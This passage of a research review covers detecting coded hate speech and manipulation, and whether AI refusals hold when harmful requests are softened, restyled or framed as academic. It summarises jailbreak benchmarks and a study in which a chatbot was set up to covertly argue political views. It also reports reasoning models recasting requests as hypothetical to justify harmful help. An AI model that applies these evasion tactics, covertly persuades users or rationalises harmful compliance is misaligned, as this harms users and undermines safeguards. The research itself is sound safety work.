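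Context helped much more when the model had to define the words. For Incels, 44.7% of Llama 3.3's definitions were correct when it saw only the word and a definition of in-group language. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, the figure rose to 90.3%. For Stormfront, 73.5% were correct with ten posts, hardly more than with one. De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront uses more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning readers cannot guess from the surrounding text. Examples can also mislead the model. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic joke, but all ten posts the model saw were about helicopters.

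Developers may have contributed to this weakness by removing toxic text from training data, which leaves models with fewer examples of extremist language. De Kock and colleagues found that further training on the forum posts made a smaller classifier better at recognising radical content. In one comparison, training on posts from Incels raised its F1 for judging the level of radicalisation from 56.9% to 62.1%, even though the test texts were mainly jihadist and far-right.

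*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tested newer models on coded language that is not hateful. Some Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints in Google Maps reviews so that business owners and translation software will not understand them. In Chinese, "newspaper eat" sounds like "not tasty" said quickly, but it makes no sense when translated into English. The dataset has 7,744 reviews, of which 900 contain coded language.

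DeepSeek-V3.2 detected coded reviews with an F1 of 0.78, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.77 and GPT-5-mini with 0.74. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. However, the results for Stormfront suggest that newer models would still do poorly when the text gives no clue to a code.

Real reviews would also produce more false alarms per correct detection than the benchmark. DeepSeek's recall of 79% and precision of 77% imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of uncoded reviews. The researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found coded language in only 19 (0.35%). At that rate, the same model would raise about 11 false alarms for each coded review it found. The true number could be lower because the researchers chose some of the benchmark's uncoded reviews for their resemblance to coded ones.

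### Why word lists decay

People who use a dog whistle need their own group to understand it and outsiders to miss it. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes a life cycle in which a term's usefulness depends on how well it meets both needs and how easily the speaker can deny the hidden meaning. As more outsiders learn the term, it hides less, and its users have a reason to replace it. Wan and colleagues describe the same trade-off in coded reviews, where funny or memorable codes spread widely but conceal less as they do.

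A term can also stay in use after it stops working as a dog whistle. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked which members of Congress mentioned Willie Horton. In 1988 the members who mentioned him were extremely conservative, but his name soon became associated with more liberal speakers, after critics called the advertisement about him racist. A filter that kept the name on its list could flag people who were criticising the original message.

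Filtering by a list of coded terms causes errors even when the list is up to date, because some of the terms also have innocent uses. Some antisemites use "bankers" as a code for Jews, but most people who write the word mean people who work in banks. Mendelsohn and colleagues also found coded terms that came from the groups under attack. Antisemites have adopted "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person, so blocking it would also silence Jewish people who use it normally.

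The proportions in Silent Signals can be used to estimate how many innocent posts a block might remove. If a word appeared in 10,000 posts and resembled the average term in that study, GPT-4 would label 1,655 of the posts as coded. At a precision of 85.3%, about 1,412 of those labels would be correct. The method was designed to avoid false alarms, so it would also miss some coded posts. The table shows what blocking the word would remove, depending on how many of the coded posts GPT-4 had found.

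| Share of coded posts that GPT-4 found | Coded posts removed | Innocent posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,412 | 8,588 |
| 50% | 2,824 | 7,176 |
| 28% | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |

Most of the removed posts would be innocent unless GPT-4 missed more than 72% of the coded ones. The innocent share would probably be higher on an ordinary platform, because the Reddit comments came from 45 forums that the researchers chose as controversial. If GPT-4 found half the coded posts, removing only the posts it labelled as coded would take down 1,412 coded posts and 243 innocent ones. That would spare nearly 7,000 innocent posts but leave the other 1,412 coded posts online.

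New terms pose a different problem because few examples of them exist. Of the 184 distinct coded expressions that Wan and colleagues found, 111 appeared only once. Kruk and colleagues had only four examples of "jogger", a racist code from 2020, in their hand-labelled test, compared with nine or ten for each of the other terms. The Incels results suggest that a few posts may be enough for a language model to work out what a term means once someone has pointed it out. A few posts are much less help in noticing the term in the first place, especially one like "jogger", which most people use when talking about running.

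## Manipulation in polite conversation

People can mislead or pressure someone with compliments, thanks and expressions of concern that would be harmless in another conversation. Moderators can search for a dog whistle once they learn what it means, but manipulation often contains no particular word or phrase they could search for.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. This description of manipulation covers a seller who lies about a car, but not a colleague who gets her way by sulking, without deceiving anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) discusses three broader accounts of manipulation.

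One account is that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, but hardly any everyday tactic bypasses reasoning completely. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum therefore defend a weaker version, in which manipulation is influence the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

The trickery account holds that a manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, excessive guilt or misplaced trust. Philosophers disagree about whether what counts as faulty depends on what the manipulator thinks or on the facts. Someone who sincerely passes on a false health scare is not manipulating anyone under the first view, but may be under the second.

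On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant but stops short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King give the example of a doctor who will clearly be upset if a patient turns down a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor.

These accounts differ on whether a teenager manipulates their parents by politely asking for a new phone every day until they give in. The requests are pressure, because refusing means hearing the question again the next day. They are neither hidden influence nor trickery, since the parents know what the teenager is doing and believe nothing false. By contrast, Shakespeare's Iago tricks Othello by posing as his friend and feeding him false suspicions, which need not involve any pressure.

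Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation without explaining what the two have in common. Robert Noggle argues that both work by causing a mistake. The target either adopts a faulty state of mind or gives in against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition will cover every case and that influence can be more or less manipulative.

Designing a filter does not require settling this dispute, but each account calls for different evidence: what the target is unaware of, whether the speaker's claims are true, or what consequences the target would face for refusing. A single message rarely contains any of this.

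### An invented example

Nina and Tom work in the same shop, and Nina wants Saturday off. On Monday she tells him, "You're the only person here I can count on." On Wednesday she says he looks tired and that she has been worried about him. Tom admits he is afraid of losing his job. On Friday she says, "The manager told me an extra Saturday would really help your reputation. You could take mine. No pressure, I'd just have to tell my mum I can't visit." Tom agrees. The manager never said that, and Nina has no plans to see her mother.

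Nina uses flattery, feigned concern, false authority and guilt, all in friendly sentences. If the manager had given that advice and her mother were expecting her, the same conversation, word for word, could be an ordinary request for a favour between friends.

Nina learned on Wednesday what Tom was afraid of and used it on Friday, so a filter that checked only Friday's message would miss the connection. "No pressure" would also be less believable if Nina were Tom's supervisor, but the phrase alone is no evidence against her, since people soften requests out of politeness. A better language model could follow the sequence if it had the whole conversation, but it still could not determine what the manager had said.

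### Condescension and the speaker's position

Whether a remark is condescending can depend on the relationship between the two people. *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) points out that a remark may be friendly between friends but condescending when a customer makes it to a shop assistant. Wang and Potts collected Reddit exchanges in which someone quoted part of a comment and called it condescending. Crowd workers checked 4,992 of these and confirmed the accusation in 3,255.

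Wang and Potts then tested whether context helped a classifier built on BERT. On a test with 20 harmless examples for each condescending one, its macro-F1 was 0.65 when given only the quoted words and 0.68 when also given the earlier part of the comment. On a balanced test, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.65. These gains are small, although Wang and Potts call the models with context far superior. The added context was only the writer's own preceding text, which would seldom reveal who had power over whom. Their shop example suggests that this information is more important.

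Condescension can also be well meant. For *Don't Patronize Me!*, Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020) collected 10,637 paragraphs from news stories about groups such as refugees and homeless people. They counted 995 as patronizing, often because the writer pitied the group or presented readers as its saviours. The best model, RoBERTa, was given one paragraph at a time. It identified 69% of the patronizing paragraphs, and 73% of those it flagged were patronizing.

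Some of RoBERTa's errors came from surface cues. It flagged a political complaint about "excruciating pressure" on Britain's health service as patronizing, probably because patronizing articles often use similarly emotional wording. Its lowest F1 score, 0.21, was on passages that praise people for the virtues hardship has supposedly given them, although human annotators agreed on these more than on any other category. The dataset had only 64 such passages, so a lack of examples may explain much of the failure.

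### Tests on whole dialogues

The best-known test of manipulation detection is *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's state of mind or perception for the manipulator's benefit. The definition mentions neither deception nor pressure, so read literally it would include an honest sales pitch. The labels therefore depended heavily on the annotators' own sense of "manipulation". Three students judged each dialogue, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.6).

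The models received the whole dialogue, six or seven lines on average, but not the rest of the film. The table shows results for the dialogues on which all three students agreed.

| Model | Manipulative dialogues caught | Flagged dialogues that were manipulative | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 68% | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 79% | 80% | 72% |
| Llama 2 13B, no examples | nearly 100% | 69% | 70% |
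| Llama 2 13B, trained on ToxiGen | nearly 100% | 69% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on MentalManip | 84% | 83% | 77% |

About 69% of these dialogues were manipulative, so a system that flagged everything would have been right more often than GPT-4 Turbo was when given no examples. Llama 2 flagged nearly everything. Training it on ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, made no difference to how well it detected manipulation, and training it on six other datasets on toxicity and mental health helped little.

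Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake profanity for manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, or 35%. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary conversation, because the team chose dialogues that contained typical manipulative phrases or that a classifier had marked as suspicious.

However, tone only partly explains the errors. GPT-4 Turbo recognized 86% of intimidation and only 40% of persuasion or seduction, which suggests that it missed gentler tactics more often. But it recognized only 26% of cases in which someone displayed anger to manipulate others.

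Newer datasets use more natural speech and avoid the exaggerated style of film scripts. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses group conversations from reality shows, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) has 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including hesitations and interruptions. *CLAIM* (2025) covers manipulation in courtroom dialogue and has the model identify the manipulator and their techniques. These datasets still supply only transcripts, which may not reveal whether a lawyer's question rests on a false premise.

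### Grooming and fraud

In grooming, an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them sexually. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) lists flattery, gifts and affection among the tactics. Early messages may therefore look like friendly chat, and a detector that flags only explicit content may warn too late.

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) attributes many false alarms to how earlier detectors were trained. Developers cut each grooming conversation into segments and labelled every segment as grooming, including the harmless ones. Detectors trained on these labels learned to treat small talk as a sign of grooming.

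An and colleagues instead used labels for individual messages. Their system reads a conversation from the start and decides after each message whether to raise an alarm. During training, it receives a reward for raising an alarm at a risky message, with a larger reward for an earlier alarm, and a penalty for raising one at a harmless message. It also receives a full reward if it stays silent throughout an ordinary chat and a full penalty if it raises no alarm in a grooming conversation.

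The team reports that this method clearly outperformed earlier ones, but the test data make it hard to know how well it would work on a real platform. The ordinary chats averaged 36 messages and the grooming chats 2,050, so length alone could separate most of them. The scoring penalizes late alarms, which limits how much a detector can gain by relying on length. The full test set has 11,733 ordinary chats and only 69 grooming ones, so a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 117 false alarms, more than the number of grooming chats.

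Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, gave their models much less context, four messages at a time. All the messages came from grooming conversations, and the models had to rate the risk as moderate, significant or severe. The correct rating depended on how many grooming tactics human annotators had found. In chats with real victims, F1 was about 0.90 for moderate risk, 0.39 to 0.43 for significant risk and 0.68 to 0.74 for severe risk. In chats where an adult decoy posed as the child, F1 for significant risk was only about 0.27. Many detectors are trained on decoy chats because real ones are hard to obtain.

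Bihani and Rayz blame the errors on indirect language, abbreviations and misspellings, especially words outside the models' vocabulary. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because chats with undercover police officers contained more of these words than chats with victims (27% against 21%), yet the models did slightly better on significant risk in the police chats. Four messages may also be too few to show what an indirect remark is leading up to.

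Results for fraud vary even more. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an affectionate online relationship with the victim before defrauding them. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues report in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) that popular safety filters detected none of their romance-baiting dialogues. But in *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), the guard model MD-Judge caught 95% of the scams in one set of complete conversations, and about 85% of the conversations it flagged were scams (an F1 of 0.90).

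The two tests used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. A complete scam usually includes the request for money or personal details, whereas a romance scam may be affectionate for a long time before anything suspicious happens. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) builds its benchmark around this problem, with scammers who may wait to make an overt request until the victim trusts them.

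Detecting a scam from the complete conversation is also less useful if the victim has already paid. *PreScam* (2026) therefore tests models on the early part of a scam, using 11,573 conversations from reports by victims and other users. Models had to judge whether a conversation was nearing its final stage and predict what the scammer would do next. They picked up some cues but struggled to track how the risk grew from message to message.

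### Covert persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can also manipulate the person it is talking to. Researchers can measure how often it uses manipulative tactics or how much it changes people's minds, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the two because an attempt at manipulation may fail. *CogManip* (2026) examined the tactics of 13 models in 1,000 conversations and found large differences between the models. However, it relied on an AI judge to recognize tactics that people interpret differently.

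Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the most realistic test of the effect on opinions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

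| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Change in overall attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people in that group. But lack of exposure only partly explains the weak effect. Among people who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

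Timing may also exaggerate the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099. This group was not random, so the figure is only weak evidence that some of the effect had faded.

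Participants who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect such a campaign by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions change and become more political. This comparison could reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single reply.

The experiment is good evidence that hidden political arguments in everyday conversations change few minds, at least when the chatbot is as restrained as this one. It is much weaker evidence about harm. A change of opinion on basic income is not in itself harmful. The study also compared hidden arguments with open ones, which can still mislead, so it did not test manipulation against honest persuasion. Many philosophers think that manipulating people can wrong them even when it does them no harm, so a small effect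 would not make the covert instruction acceptable. Velez and colleagues add that a shift of this size could matter in a close election.

The result should not be extended to scams, because basic income rarely came up in everyday use, while in a romance scam the relationship is the subject of every conversation. In a week-long study by Gressel and colleagues, people trusted an AI agent more than human operators, and a larger share (46%) complied with its request.

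### Tact, care and negotiation

Much ordinary kindness would count as manipulation under a broad definition. Cohen includes small efforts to calm someone's insecurities or smooth over an awkward moment, and argues that manipulation is therefore not typically bad. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people usually mean the word as a criticism. A platform that labeled a conversation manipulative would be making an accusation, whatever definition its developers intended.

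Honest persuasion can also appeal to feelings. A graphic warning about smoking may frighten people without telling them anything new, and few would call it manipulative. A seller who mentions another interested buyer gives useful information if that buyer exists and deceives the customer if not. A friend might play on someone's fears to stop them from returning to an abusive partner. That may well be manipulation, but a filter that blocked the message could leave the person worse off. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates identifying manipulation from judging its morality.

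A filter that was as accurate on private conversations as GPT-4 Turbo was on the film dialogues would raise many false alarms. If one conversation in 20 were manipulative, it would correctly flag 34 of every 1,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 330. The real figures should be better, because models have improved since 2024 and ordinary chats are probably easier to classify than the selected film scenes. But manipulation may be rarer than one in 20, which would increase the ratio of false alarms to correct flags.

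Describing the worrying feature instead of judging the speaker can reduce the damage. The philosopher Anne Barnhill recommends a similar approach for applied ethics, in which one identifies what prompted the charge of manipulation and then asks whether that sort of influence is a problem. A chat service could point out that someone the user has never met is asking for money, which is useful to know whether or not the request is honest. Subtler features are harder to name reliably. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo which techniques a manipulative dialogue contained, it gave exactly the right set only 22% of the time, even when given examples.

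## Whether refusals hold when a harmful request is worded politely

In tests, adding only politeness to a harmful request makes little difference to whether an AI model refuses it. When researchers rewrite the requests more thoroughly, models that had refused nearly all of them answer most, but the rewriting changes much more than the tone.

### How refusal benchmarks work

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests with a rule for deciding whether a model helped. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built one, *SORRY-Bench*, after finding that ten earlier datasets covered some risks, such as fraud, far more than others, such as self-harm. They defined 44 categories of risk and collected ten requests for each, writing new ones where the older datasets had too few. All 440 requests are phrased as commands, so differences in phrasing do not distort comparisons between categories.

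Researchers send every request to the model, and a judge, usually another language model, classifies the answers. In SORRY-Bench, an answer counts as help if it contains substantial content that assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. An answer that begins with "Sure" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal. The share of requests the model helps with is in effect the attack success rate.

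The choice of automatic judge matters a great deal. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 answers by hand and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well automatic judges agreed with these labels. A small language model trained on some of the labels scored 0.81, a search for typical refusal phrases scored 0.37, and Perspective API, which reacts mainly to rude wording, scored 0.01.

The score also depends on what the benchmark counts as unsafe. Of the 56 models in the original test, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 helped with fewer than 10% of the requests, GPT-4o with 30%, and eight models with more than half. But the 44 categories include legal advice, which most of the models gave freely, so a score of 30% does not mean that 30% of the answers were dangerous.

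### Alarming words in AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited two of the most widely used benchmarks, AdvBench (520 requests) and the standard version of HarmBench (200). Both researchers work for Labelbox, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI and could benefit from the conclusion that existing datasets are poor.

They listed the most frequent words and short phrases in the two benchmarks. Alarming terms such as "steal" and "without getting caught" dominated. People who want help with a crime have little reason to use such terms, and a model could score well just by reacting to them. The audit shows that the benchmark requests are blunt and repetitive, but it did not compare them with real malicious requests, so it does not show how much the two differ.

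Golchin and Wetter looked for near-duplicates by turning each request into an embedding and measuring the similarity of every pair. At a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Near-duplicates were much less common in HarmBench, where 16% of requests had one at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems.

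AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207 when the researchers kept only one from each group of near-duplicates, using a threshold of 0.9. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so a high refusal rate on AdvBench rests on fewer than 520 separate tests.

Removing the alarming words raised the average attack success rate against ten models from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

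### Restyled requests on 31 models

A larger test in April 2026 found a similar pattern. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests from AILuminate, an existing safety benchmark, and on restyled versions of them. The attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and about 55% for the restyled ones. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

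Restyling the requests raised the attack success rate for every provider's models, by amounts ranging from 14 percentage points for Anthropic to 72.5 for Moonshot AI. On the restyled requests, Anthropic's models had the lowest rate, at 17%, followed by MiniMax's at 29%. OpenAI's and Qwen's were around 42%, and several providers' rates were above 65%.

All the models were tested with the same rewriting, so differences between the models must explain this spread. Some models may be better trained, or some may be more likely to refuse any strange request, harmful or not. Testing restyled harmless requests would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark contains only harmful ones.

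The weakness extended to serious harms. Attack success rates were 57% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 56% for cyberattacks and 55% for harmful manipulation.

### Smaller changes of style

Xie and colleagues tested milder changes in 2024 by producing 20 variations of every request in SORRY-Bench. The table shows how some of these variations changed the share of requests that eight models answered.

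| Variation | Change across the eight models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| Translated into French | −1 to +8 |
| Persuasive argument added | 0 to +67 |

Six of the eight models refused questions slightly more often than commands, even though questions are usually more polite. Technical terms made every model more likely to help. Persuasion had by far the largest effect, but unlike tone alone, it gives the model a reason to comply.

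These models are now old. *PsychoSafe* (2026) repeated the test on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer open model. It answered 21.8% of the requests when they were written in slang, which was above its rate for the unaltered requests, and 16.1% when they were framed as role play, which was below it. Translating the requests into Tamil raised the rate to 34.7%, a larger effect than either change of style.

Polite wording did not increase unsafe behavior in two studies that tested it directly. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested 16 models on requests from three datasets. The models gave unsafe answers to 4.4%, 11.7% and 7.8% of the polite or formal versions, compared with averages of about 5%, 32% and 10% for the originals. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) gave harmful tasks in Korean to three Qwen3 models that could use tools. The models broke safety rules in 11 of 468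 runs with neutral wording and 11 of 468 with polite wording.

### What else the rewriting changes

Politeness had almost no effect in these two studies, while restyling raised the attack success rate from 4% to 55%. The larger rewrites change more than tone, which probably explains much of the difference.

The restyled requests in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark also give the model an analytical task. Galisai and colleagues added the task to set the model's tendency to help against its training to refuse. The task might therefore distract a model into answering a harmful request that it would have refused if only the style had changed. Testing the style and the task separately would show how much each contributes.

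Golchin and Wetter's rewrites can also move a request into a fictional setting. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the answer would also be useful in reality. Nearly all the unsafe answers met this test, so they seem to have remained harmful despite the change of setting. But the models may have complied because the setting was fictional rather than because the alarming words were gone. The researchers also used GPT-5.1 for both the rewriting and the grading, and it could have favoured its own interpretation of what a rewrite meant.

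**Changes in what the user asks for.** *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that five models complied more often when a request framed harm as an engineering or optimization problem. In its clearest example, the models never helped to exploit migrants but helped with 84.4% of requests about monitoring workers. Those are different activities, and monitoring workers is often legal, so the gap is weak evidence that technical language increases compliance.

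The same difficulty affects *Behind the Mask* (Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2025), which tests whether models notice hidden dangers in 400 "harmful" engineering requests written for the study. One is for a fast, lightweight drone and another is for a way to clean up industrial pollution. Both are dual-use, so a model that answers them may have judged them correctly.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether AI agents would agree to open a web page for 147 harmful purposes, varying the topic, the action requested and the level of detail independently. Describing the action neutrally raised acceptance by 19 points on average, although the effect ranged from −6 to +40 across seven models. According to the paper, neutral wording also changed the meaning of a request and how easily someone could act on it, so the 19 points do not measure wording alone.

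The same experiment provides some evidence that models react to more than an alarming topic. When the researchers kept the harmful topic but changed the goal to something protective or educational, six of the seven models accepted at least 99.7% of the requests.

Panda and Rai report that changing the style of a request raised attack success by up to 57 points. This figure seems to count a request as answered if any of eleven styles worked. On HarmBench, the average rate across models was 36% for the more natural rewrites, but no single style exceeded 14%. Eleven attempts will usually succeed more often than one, even if no style has any special effect. The comparison is still useful for estimating what a persistent user could achieve.

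### When tone explains the difference

A difference between two versions of a request is good evidence about tone if the experiment meets four conditions:

1. Both versions ask for the same thing in the same detail, and independent readers confirm this.
2. Neither version adds a task, a story, a reason to comply or much extra text.
3. The same judge grades both answers against the original aim, as in Karne's experiment, which holds intent fixed while varying explicitness.
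4. Both versions get the same number of attempts.

The experiment should also include harmless requests with the same changes of tone. Otherwise, a tone that makes a model more active in general could look like one that weakens its refusals.

Kim's study comes closest to this design. Kim paired 52 harmful tasks with harmless ones on related topics and wrote each in six forms, keeping the goal and the available tools the same. Three native Korean speakers checked that the requests kept their meaning. The harmless tasks showed that politeness made Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, much more willing to act. It completed only 12% of them with neutral wording but 67% with polite wording. Yet its safety violations rose only from 0 to 3 in 156 runs.

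The results for urgent requests show why the second condition matters. Urgent requests led to the most violations in all three models, but those requests also included an instruction to skip the usual checks. Without that instruction, urgent wording still led to more violations than neutral wording of similar length, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

In the harmful tasks in Kim's study, the models also saw a label naming the form of the request, so they may have responded to the label as well as the wording. Kim reports no unsafe answers when the models had no tools, but the scoring was based on expressions of compliance and refusal. A similar method agreed poorly with human judges in SORRY-Bench, so Kim's scorer may have missed some unsafe answers. The models were also small, and politeness could have a different effect in larger models or other languages.

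### Results from Anthropic's system cards

Developers also test disguised requests before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers clearly harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system prompt (standing instructions that an operator adds to every conversation) and to 99.53% with the one from Anthropic's consumer app. The system prompt cut harmful responses by about nine-tenths, while refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

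Those averages do not separate blunt requests from disguised ones, but Anthropic's reviewers noticed a weakness when they read the conversations. The model was slightly more willing than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. In some long conversations about child safety, it also accepted a stated academic or protective purpose and gave specific details about grooming tactics. Anthropic says these answers would not meaningfully help an abuser because protective literature is equally detailed. The card has no figures on how often academic wording changed the outcome.

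Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested Fable 5.1 as part of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. It used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

In another test, the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, so the testers left out both the objective and the target. Six of ten sessions still produced no working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). The other four produced one, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Refusals based on the text of a request could hardly have prevented those four exploits, because each request looked like ordinary or defensive work.

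When a request's purpose is unclear, a model can ask about it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 raised concerns about a request's goal earlier than Sonnet 4.6 did, for instance by asking what something was for before starting work. Sonnet 5 also refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but it refused more harmless ones as well.

Anthropic added harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. According to CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a secondhand summary, these tests present harmful aims as legitimate professional work, and the model responded harmlessly more than 99% of the time. In tests by Galisai and colleagues, Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 17% of restyled requests. The two sets of tests may have used different models and standards, but the gap suggests that a model can resist one kind of disguise and still fail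 against another.

### When the model supplies the academic purpose

A user does not always have to describe a request as academic, because the model may do so itself. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,018 traces, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer, from four open models. They chose only traces that an earlier project had labelled harmful or partly harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted all 56,931 sentences in the traces into 16 categories, using human-labelled examples.

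In 660 sentences, the model recast the request as educational, academic, fictional or hypothetical, so that its safety rules no longer seemed to apply. Kakkar and colleagues call this "constraint reframing". In another 780 sentences, the model assumed the user had a good motive and treated this as a reason to help. Some of the original requests were attempts to get around safety training, so users may have suggested a few of these excuses.

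Together, the two categories make up only 2.5% of the sentences, but one such sentence may be enough to change the outcome. Still, they were probably not the most common route to a harmful answer. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor a justification for helping, though this count excludes justifications from earlier in the trace.

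The dataset cannot show how often such excuses lead to harm, because it excludes traces in which the model refused safely. In a separate example, Gemma-2-9B assumed that a user who asked about trapping wild birds had an educational purpose, but still declined to give instructions.

A model can also recognise harm and help anyway. In 678 sentences, the models added a warning or disclaimer while still providing harmful content. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes experiments that may explain this. Language models appear to represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and some attacks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal in place. An unsafe answer to a polite request therefore does not prove that the politeness kept the model from recognising the harm.

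A monitor could check the model's reasoning for these excuses before the model answers, but they are still hard to identify. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model that Kakkar and colleagues tested, reached a macro-F1 of 0.56 when sorting sentences into the 16 categories. A much smaller model trained on the dataset reached 0.64.

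## How wording changes the verdicts of guard models

A guard model may still stop a polite harmful request that gets past a model's refusal training. It adds protection only if it catches requests that the model would have answered. Karne measured this in the most detail by varying the wording of harmful requests while keeping their aim the same.

### One request in three wordings

Karne took 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and kept 647, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version.

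| Level | Wording |
|---|---|
| Indirect | How might someone whose routine has changed bring a gym membership to a close? |
| Direct | How do I cancel my gym membership? |
| Blunt | I'm sick of my gym and want to stop paying it. Tell me how to quit. |

All three ask for the same instructions, but they differ in explicitness, meaning how directly a text states its aim.

Each original request kept its wording and served as the version for the level of explicitness it matched, and Claude Opus 5 wrote versions for the other two levels. Two language models then scored every version for explicitness from 1 to 10. Karne accepted a set only if each level scored at least two points above the one below it and both models judged that all three versions requested the same thing in the same detail.

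Two people checked 100 of the sets. They judged that the request stayed the same across versions in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They had more trouble telling direct from blunt wording, and put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets (guessing would give 17%). The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore fairly reliable, but small differences between direct and blunt wording may mean little.

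The main model tested, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, received every version of each request eight times. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests (53%) in indirect wording, 71 (11%) in direct wording and 12 (2%) in blunt wording. Someone who tried only once would get fewer answers, but the comparison is fair because each wording had the same number of attempts.

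Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. A softened request could be asking for something milder that deserves an answer, so Karne graded each answer against the original request instead of the softened version. Two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two human annotators read 200 of the answers. One judged 194 usable for the original purpose, and the other judged all 198 that they rated usable. For these requests, softer wording therefore usually led to real help with the same harmful aim.

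### Four guards on the same requests

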